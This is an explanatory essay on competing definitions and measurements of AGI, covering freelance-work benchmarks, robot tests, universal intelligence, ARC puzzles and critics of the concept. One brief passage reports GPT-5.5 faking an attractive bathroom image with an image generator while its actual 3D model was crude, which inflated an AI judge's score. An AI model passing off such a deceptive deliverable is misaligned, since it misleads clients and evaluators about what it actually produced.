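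In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole projects without help. They bought past work from freelancers on Upwork, a website for hiring remote workers, and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include product designs, animations, architectural plans, data analysis and video games. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

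The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Its successes were mostly on cheap projects, so it "earned" only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Many failed attempts were far from acceptable. Agents submitted corrupted files, an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree 94 per cent of the time. The researchers checked every success again, which is a better safeguard.

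### Why the results were so far apart

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were all tested on both benchmarks in 2025, so a difference between models can't explain a gap between almost half and almost nothing. The scoring rules can't explain much of it either, since both compare the AI's product with a professional's and count a tie as a success. The freelance projects were longer, but length doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long people had taken, the success rate didn't fall as the projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly.

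The main cause was probably the kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Language models were already good at those. Freelance projects more often require someone to build a 3D model or edit a video, then check the result and fix any mistakes. Agents in 2025 were bad at checking anything they had to see or hear, though they succeeded at some sound editing, logo design, report writing and charting with code.

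GDPval excluded the conversations and tacit knowledge that make real jobs harder, so it probably made AI look more capable of office work than it was in 2025. The Remote Labor Index probably made AI look less capable of remote work than it was, because it excluded work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which is one of the things language models do best.

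The gap has since narrowed considerably. The Center for AI Safety, which built the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent less than a year after the first results. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, against about 21 per cent for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a sixteenfold increase over the first results in about thirteen months.

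Some of the increase came from giving the AI more resources. By the time of Fable 5, the testers gave each model up to 24 hours, a computer with more than thirty professional programs, and another AI agent to criticise its drafts. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, close to the $200 that a freelancer had charged for the median project. An AI can therefore match a freelancer's quality without being much cheaper.

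These tests still need human judges, which makes them expensive to grade, even though work may be easier to observe than intelligence. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human judgments of older models. The AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around it, which is the skill the AI workers lacked.

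OpenAI has been less forthcoming about its own test. It said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably marked the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the model, which left open whether it met the Charter's standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports other evidence, including a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. That test is relevant to office work but doesn't compare the model with professionals.

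Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) set tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed all of one Epoch researcher's tasks, though the researcher expected that to change by the end of the decade. The 65 per cent is a share of the points on a marking scheme, and a report that earns two-thirds of the points may still need a day's work before it can be published.

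### Physical work

In the invented town, cleaners and electricians work more than half the hours, but neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index would test an AI on their manual work. This omission hardly mattered until recently, because language models were so poor at controlling robots. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that engineers had already trained.

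Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a harder test from November 2026. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. With ten tasks, each model had 100 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

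The average hides large differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together left only five dishes in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The successes are closer to light factory work than to housework. Even if it can find checkmate, a robot that can't load a washing machine would not be much use in a household.

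Results from real robots are lower but rising fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a two-armed robot and attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months before. It tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had previously managed in the test. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, which sells robot evaluations, finds a similar trend across five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over one year, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Playground also found that robots are still slow.

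People who design these tests have underestimated the pace before. The man interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* chose everyday tasks, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, because he thought they would require a sense of touch. Robots learned them from cameras and human demonstrations within months. Still, an 80 per cent success rate is far below what an employer expects of a cleaner. If physical work counts and work is measured in hours, AI in late 2026 was a long way from doing most of it.

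### Adoption, prices and profit

An AI might be able to do most jobs without actually doing them. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a survey in which 78 per cent of firms used AI but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over three years. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that US unemployment was 4.03 per cent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025.

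There are some signs that AI agents are affecting hiring. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated companies' exposure to agents from how closely their share prices moved with weekly agent use, then compared this with 34.8 million job advertisements. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure predicted 2.11 per cent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, with the drop concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices are an indirect measure because they reflect what investors believe about a company, but the pattern is what one would expect if agents were starting to do junior work.

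Weak employment effects don't show that an AI lacks ability. The Charter requires AGI to "outperform" humans, not "replace" them, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy. But the definition then loses some of its appeal, because the effects that society will feel come from adoption. And if employment figures can't show whether AGI exists, researchers have to rely on tests like GDPval, so the definition is not much easier to apply than a list of mental abilities.

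Another difficulty is that automation changes what work is worth. Suppose customers spend $1,000 a week on services, and an AI learns to do $800 worth of them for $8. The AI does 80 per cent of the work by value at the old prices, but under 4 per cent at the new prices, because customers now spend only $208 in total. Measured at the new prices, an AI that does the same work more cheaply is further from doing most economically valuable work.

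The obvious solution is to fix the list of work and its prices in advance, as statisticians do when they measure inflation. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a measure they call "autoflation", the fall in the cost of a fixed bundle of projects when customers use the cheapest acceptable method for each:

autoflation = 1 − (cost using people or AI, whichever is cheaper) / (cost using only people)

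In the example it is 1 − 208/1,000, or 79 per cent, and it can only rise as AI gets cheaper.

If the list of economically valuable work is fixed at a particular date, whether a system counts as AGI depends on the date chosen. In 1800 most people in most countries worked on the land, and machines now outperform people at most of what those farmers did. Judged by a list from 1800, tractors and combine harvesters would come close to being AGI. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition excludes most of them, because they need drivers.

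Mazeika and colleagues also argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it could do the new jobs that displaced workers move into. When calculators replaced people who did calculations for a living, those people retrained for work the machines couldn't do. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without narrow training for the test, would probably have the general skills to do new jobs as they appeared. This argument seems right for one general system, but it is much less convincing for thousands of specialised programs, which OpenAI's wording also allows.

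Profit is a worse measure than the value of the work, although OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once tied AGI to 100 billion dollars in profit. If two companies own equally capable systems, competition may force their prices down until neither makes much money, while a company with no rivals could grow rich from a weaker system. It is harder to mislead customers who are spending their own money than to game a benchmark, but sales would reflect those customers' judgment as well as profit does. The Charter's definition also doesn't mention profit.

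### Unpaid work and learning

Measuring economic value by wages leaves out unpaid work. Childcare counts when a nursery charges for it but not when a parent provides it at home. A defender of the definition could value unpaid care at what it would cost to hire someone to do it. This would make the standard harder to meet, since so much of that care is physical. It would also raise the question of what it means to outperform a parent, since a child may want only that parent.

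Learning is a more serious omission, since an AI with a fixed set of skills could meet the definition and be unable to do the job when the work changed. One reply is that jobs already require learning, because employees have to pick up a client's habits or new software every few weeks, and a system that couldn't do this would soon fall behind. That fairly describes most jobs, but neither test checks for it, because GDPval tasks are single requests with no follow-up and the Remote Labor Index excludes any project that requires contact with the client.

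## The view that AGI means being able to learn anything new

Tests based on lists of mental abilities or jobs measure skills that a system already has. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a paper written at Google, argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because intelligence is the ability to acquire skills and a skill is only the result. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn much else. Deep Blue's chess skill doesn't show that it had this ability, because its engineers did the learning.

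### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to make this precise came from Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the common core of many informal definitions to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

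Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on an agreed computer, called the reference machine. The sum Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

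Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58 next.

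A game with two buttons shows how the formula works. A correct press earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total can't exceed 1. In the first environment, the left button is always correct, and in the second, the right button is. In the third, a press is correct if it differs from the previous one, so the first press earns nothing.

One agent, the learner, starts with the left button, repeats any press that earns a reward and switches buttons after any that doesn't. The other, the alternator, starts with left and switches buttons after every press, whatever happens. The program lengths are invented.

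| Environment | Length in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Alternator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Right pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Switching pays | 5 | 1/32 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.39** | **0.27** |

The alternator plays the third game perfectly but still scores lower overall. Legg and Hutter say Deep Blue would similarly score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. They weren't sure how well people would do, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

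One objection is that nobody can calculate the sum, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment, so K is not computable. Legg and Hutter compare this with the definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, which mathematicians keep even though they can only check for some regularities. A practical test could generate environments at random and try the agent in a sample of them. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building such a test is not straightforward.

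A worse problem is that the scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose another computer needs five bits to describe each of the first two environments and two bits for the third. The learner now scores 0.13 and the alternator 0.16, though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter conceded that the ranking of two agents can depend on the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike proved that a bad choice of machine can make even the theoretically perfect agent behave terribly, and they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

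*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, because preferring simple explanations is a good policy only in a world where simple explanations tend to be true. But the no-free-lunch theorems show that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

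### No free lunch

Suppose the button game lasts three rounds, one button pays in each, and all eight possible sequences of paying buttons are equally likely. Whatever a player has seen so far, the next paying button is as likely to be left as right. The learner, the alternator and any other strategy therefore all average one and a half correct presses out of three. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to search and learning algorithms. Any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems if every problem is equally likely.

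The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is good at everything without assuming anything, but they don't show that general intelligence is impossible. They give equal weight to every problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern to learn. Real problems come from a world with stable physical laws, and a learner whose assumptions suit that world can do better than chance on an enormous range of them.

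Chollet goes further and argues that human intelligence is specialised too. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next. He therefore thinks it unsound to aim for AGI in an absolute sense. He rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and instead measures intelligence over a stated range of tasks, choosing ones that matter to people. He seems right, so "able to learn anything" has to mean "able to learn anything a person could".

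### Learning efficiency

Chollet's measure also takes account of how a system got its skill. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, developers can "buy" almost any level of performance at a known task. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Roughly, each task contributes:

value of the task × expected value of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

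Priors are the information needed to solve the task that the system already has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Both are measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program that the untrained system and the simplest rule that works on the training examples do not supply.

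Chollet illustrates this last idea with an example in which preparing for unexpected cases needs a longer program than the simplest rule. A program learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

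Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task, with skill and value both set to 1. The figures are invented.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because information it fails to absorb counts again the next time. The pre-programmed system needed almost no practice, but it scores lowest because its developers had already built in nearly all of the solution.

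This formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, since it also depends on shortest programs. Chollet doesn't offer it as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A mathematician who learned slowly but then proved theorems nobody else could prove would get a poor score, though few people would call them unintelligent.

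### A puzzle with no instructions

To test the idea in practice, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. In one of them, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. Nobody tells the solver this. It sees a few pairs of grids, each with a starting picture and the correct result, and then a new starting picture. A solver might proceed as follows:

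1. Group the coloured squares into objects, here a red shape and a blue shape.
2. Compare each start with its result. The blue shape stays where it was, while the red one keeps its form but changes position.
3. Look for a rule that fits every pair. "Move red three squares" might fit one pair and fail on another with a wider gap. "Move red towards blue until they touch" would fit both.
4. Draw the whole answer, including the size of the grid. A single wrong square means failure, though the original rules allowed three attempts.

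The puzzles require no language or school knowledge. They assume only what Chollet believes people are more or less born with, such as a sense that objects persist, some idea of goals, counting up to about ten and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and he kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. He admitted that ARC doesn't measure how much generalisation its puzzles require, that nobody had shown that a good score predicts anything else, and that there might be shortcuts that require no intelligence.

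### Three versions of ARC

The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on its private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual contest based on the puzzles. In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that looked able to solve the puzzles. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the tests, says the benchmark pinpointed the 2024 arrival of "AI reasoning systems", models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

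ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same grid format but puzzles that were harder for machines. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. The best contest entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle. At the end of that year ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that repeatedly refined answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54 per cent for $30. Seven months later Opus 5 reached 90.4 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with a score of 91.25 per cent, using a system that runs offline, and that three other teams passed 85 per cent.

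ARC Prize publishes costs because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence. Chollet's formula, though, measures efficiency in terms of information rather than money, and a cheap system may have needed far more training data than an expensive one.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The agent has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning.

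The scoring also changed, and is now much closer to Chollet's idea because it measures how much experience of a game the player needed. About 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. The baseline is fairly demanding, since it excludes people who gave up on the level.

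The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 per cent at launch to 7.78 per cent in early July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model. By December, other models had similar gaps between their scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
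|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories so it can keep using them. GPT-6 Astra did better with the provider's settings, and the whole test cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 under the standard harness. A human player cost roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each game completed, though most of that paid for the person's time.

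### Whether the software counts

Much of the excitement over ARC in the summer of 2026 was about software built around a model. In August NVIDIA (2026) announced that AVO, its agent system, had raised Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 per cent. The two scores are not directly comparable. The 30 per cent came from ARC Prize's own testing, but outside systems' scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from public games, which developers can study while they build their software. According to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize runs outside systems on hidden puzzles only for the first two versions of the test.

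The public games can still show how much the software around a model matters. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the public games without the harness and 95 per cent with it. Its weights, the numbers set by training, were the same both times.

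Chollet's definition applies to a whole system, so in principle a test can include the software. But anything the developers put into the system before the test counts as a prior. If they add knowledge of how the games work, they have done some of the learning themselves. According to The Decoder, Chollet has ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. General settings that any customer can use are acceptable if the developer states them and their cost.

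OpenAI's settings pass this test easily. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI was puzzled that a model capable of solving open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. A person who forgot every thought except those written on a notepad would also play badly, but that would not show a poor ability to learn.

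The harness from Zeng and colleagues is a harder case. It contains no solution to any game, but it does instruct the model to behave like a scientist, and deciding to do that is arguably the hardest part of the problem. Running the same software, unchanged, on a very different task that is also unfamiliar could settle the matter. If it works there too, the system has a general method of learning, regardless of who came up with the method. If the developers have to rewrite the software, they are still doing part of the learning.

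### What a solved version shows

In 2019 Chollet predicted that a system able to solve ARC as well as people would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. Results on the first two versions of ARC give the prediction little support. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored nearly perfectly on the first version and 90 per cent on the second, but initially only 30 per cent on the third. Some of that shortfall was probably due to the harness. Still, what these models had learned from the static puzzles in the first two versions didn't prepare them to explore the games in the third under the same conditions.

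GPT-6 Astra's result is much stronger evidence. With its provider's settings and at its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. The result is also hard to attribute to memorised skill, because the records of play show the model inventing a compact notation for each game, with the positions of objects, the effects of its actions and its plan.

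The score doesn't account for priors, the knowledge a player brings to the test. A player that learns a new game efficiently may already have years of relevant practice, and GPT-6 Astra had learned from a vast amount of text and code before it saw a game. Chollet's 2019 paper says that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, which would rule out every leading model. The human players also had prior knowledge, and many of them had presumably played video games.

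Systems that start with almost nothing are a better test of learning itself, and they score much lower. CompressARC, a network that trains on a single puzzle with no earlier training, solved between 20 and 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch using only the benchmark's own puzzles and solved 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a newer one, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Leading models are therefore very good at learning new games, but largely because of everything they learned beforehand. Whether this disqualifies them as AGI depends on whether the test is how efficiently they learned in the first place or what they can learn now.

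ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra meets this standard. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. The foundation plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027, about inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which weakens any charge that it is now changing its standard. A more serious worry is that most people seldom invent anything new. If ordinary people can't pass the fourth version as they passed the others, a machine's failure on it will not show that the machine learns less well than a person.

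### Learning after training

A player of ARC-AGI-3 can forget a game after learning it without lowering its score. Chollet's formalism likewise assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says it could be extended to lifelong learning. People build on what they have already learned, which researchers call continual learning. Somebody who has played forty unfamiliar games is usually quicker at the forty-first, and a new employee is more useful in the second year than in the first week.

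The leading models mostly cannot learn new things by updating their weights, which stay fixed after release. Any apparent learning during a task happens in the text the model is currently reading and in files it can reopen later. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, whose agents try short sequences of actions, then write down the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without its weights being trained on the test games.

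Files can hold skills, since a script that solves one maze may solve the next. An agent that kept its files from job to job would improve with experience, and on the earlier principle of judging only results, it wouldn't matter that its network had stayed the same. But a model with ten thousand pages of notes has to find the right page, and may not know that it exists, whereas a chess player with ten thousand games behind them sees a good move at once. Developers can put such experience into the weights by training the next model on it, but the copy that did the work doesn't learn from that training.

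None of the ARC versions would reveal this weakness. A test for it could give a system a hundred related jobs over several months, then compare its performance on the last ten with that of a copy that had not done the first ninety.

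## The view that AGI is the wrong target

Some researchers don't think AGI is worth defining, whether in terms of mental abilities, paid work or learning. A few think the concept is confused. Others accept that a system might meet one of these definitions, but think people would do better research or make better plans if they stopped aiming for AGI. A good response to one of these objections often doesn't address the other.

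### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025. He said people seem to have general intelligence only because they judge themselves by the problems they can think of, and "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (Fast Company, 2025).

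He then co-wrote a fuller case. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution fitted people for the narrow range of tasks that mattered to their survival. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Chess programs beat him easily, so in the paper's view Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess" and is good only by the standard of humans, who are bad at it.

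They require any goal for AI research to be achievable, consistent with its name and measurable. In their view, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence isn't achievable because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They also think definitions that refer to people are inconsistent with the word "general" because people aren't general, and that OpenAI's definition isn't measurable because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

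Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that brains are "extremely general" because in principle they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This standard is too low, because with unlimited time a program that tried every possible answer would solve any problem whose answer it could check, and nobody would call it intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

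That fraction doesn't matter much, though, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn, and being unable to solve those doesn't make people specialists. "General" is also usually a comparison. A general hospital treats a wide range of illnesses compared with an eye clinic, but it doesn't have to treat everything. The inventors of the term AGI wanted a contrast with programs that could do only one thing, and people are general by that standard. Hassabis made a better point when he said it was amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all. LeCun's objection is a good reason not to treat human ability as a ceiling, but it doesn't undermine the idea of a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

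Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, which is close to Chollet's definition without the human benchmark. SAI is harder to achieve than AGI under most definitions. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires AI to outperform people only at most economically valuable work.

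SAI doesn't yet meet Goldfeder and colleagues' own requirement that a goal be measurable. Suppose one system learns a new board game in an hour and a new language in a year, while another needs a day for the game and a month for the language. Which of them learns faster overall depends on how much weight the tester gives each task. Goldfeder and colleagues also count tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which they don't define.

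Goldfeder and colleagues advise building specialised systems. When computing power is limited, a system that only predicts protein shapes should do it better than one that also folds laundry, and training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at each. But GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model and the successor to GPT-6 Astra, mastered unfamiliar games and tied a knot with robot arms. The researchers allow for this by saying a broad model may contain specialised parts. If so, their advice doesn't rule out building a broad model.

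A general system can also use specialist tools. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that an AI agent asked to play chess could simply download a chess engine.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects more broadly that general intelligence doesn't refer to anything real. She compares it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning objects gave off. One possible reply is in the title of 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on a physics blog. A machine that could do most jobs would matter even if psychologists abandoned the idea of general intelligence. Vallor's objection is a problem only for definitions that assume a single underlying quantity, and neither OpenAI's definition nor the list of ten abilities needs one.

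### Whether any threshold is well defined

Another complaint is that nobody can say where AGI begins. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, calls AGI "undefinable", partly because it is unclear what "everything" means in the phrase "an AI that can do everything".

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to turn this complaint into mathematics. The paper defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, learning, transfer between tasks and robustness to changes in them. Each condition is relative to a scoring rule, a budget of resources and a task distribution μ, which specifies how often each task comes up. The breadth condition is:

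P(score on a task drawn from μ ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. Majumdar proves this by comparing a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. The theorem is correct but not very surprising. Whether someone counts as a good driver also depends on the roads they are tested on, since every driver would crash on some road.

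Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI. The proof doesn't show this, because it uses a change larger than δ, the failure rate that the breadth condition allows. Suppose δ is 5 per cent and a system fails 2 per cent of the time. Shifting 3 per cent of the distribution to tasks that it always fails raises its failure rate to at most 5 per cent, so it still passes. A system with failure rate f still meets the breadth condition after any shift no larger than δ − f, so only a system already at the limit could lose its status through an arbitrarily small change.

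The theorem against universal robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar concludes that a system isn't robust if some change lowers its score on any share of tasks, however small. That follows only if the allowed share is zero. If the condition allows 5 per cent and the change affects 1 per cent, the system meets it.

Another theorem limits how far a system's average score on n practice tasks can differ, on average, from its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution:

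average gap ≤ √(2I/n)

I is the amount of information about the practice tasks that the system retains. With 10,000 practice tasks and scores from 0 to 1, the gap is at most 0.1 when I is 50 and 0.02 when I is 2. The formula implies that when I is small, the practice score is a good guide to performance on new tasks, because a system that retains little about particular tasks can't have memorised them. Majumdar concludes the opposite, that when I is small, good practice results can't establish that a system will do well on new tasks.

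The most dramatic claim is that no program, including the AI itself, can reliably determine whether a system is AGI. It rests on Rice's theorem, under which no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents must finish within a fixed budget, so a tester can run one on a random sample of tasks and estimate its failure rate.

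Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers often prove facts about particular programs. An AI could check that its successor writes better code without settling whether either of them is AGI. The theorem therefore doesn't show that plans for AI to improve itself are misconceived, although Majumdar suggests it does.

The valid part of the objection is that AGI forecasts need to state the tasks, the pass mark and the budget. Majumdar calls AGI timelines a "category error" because they usually omit these details, but forecasters can add them. A car's fuel consumption also depends on where people drive it, so regulators specify a standard test.

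Machines could exceed human level even if "human level" has no precise boundary. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day paper, makes this point through a parody argument that machines can never be larger than people. It lists height, weight, volume and "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height" as possible meanings of "human-level largeness", and concludes that the idea is meaningless.

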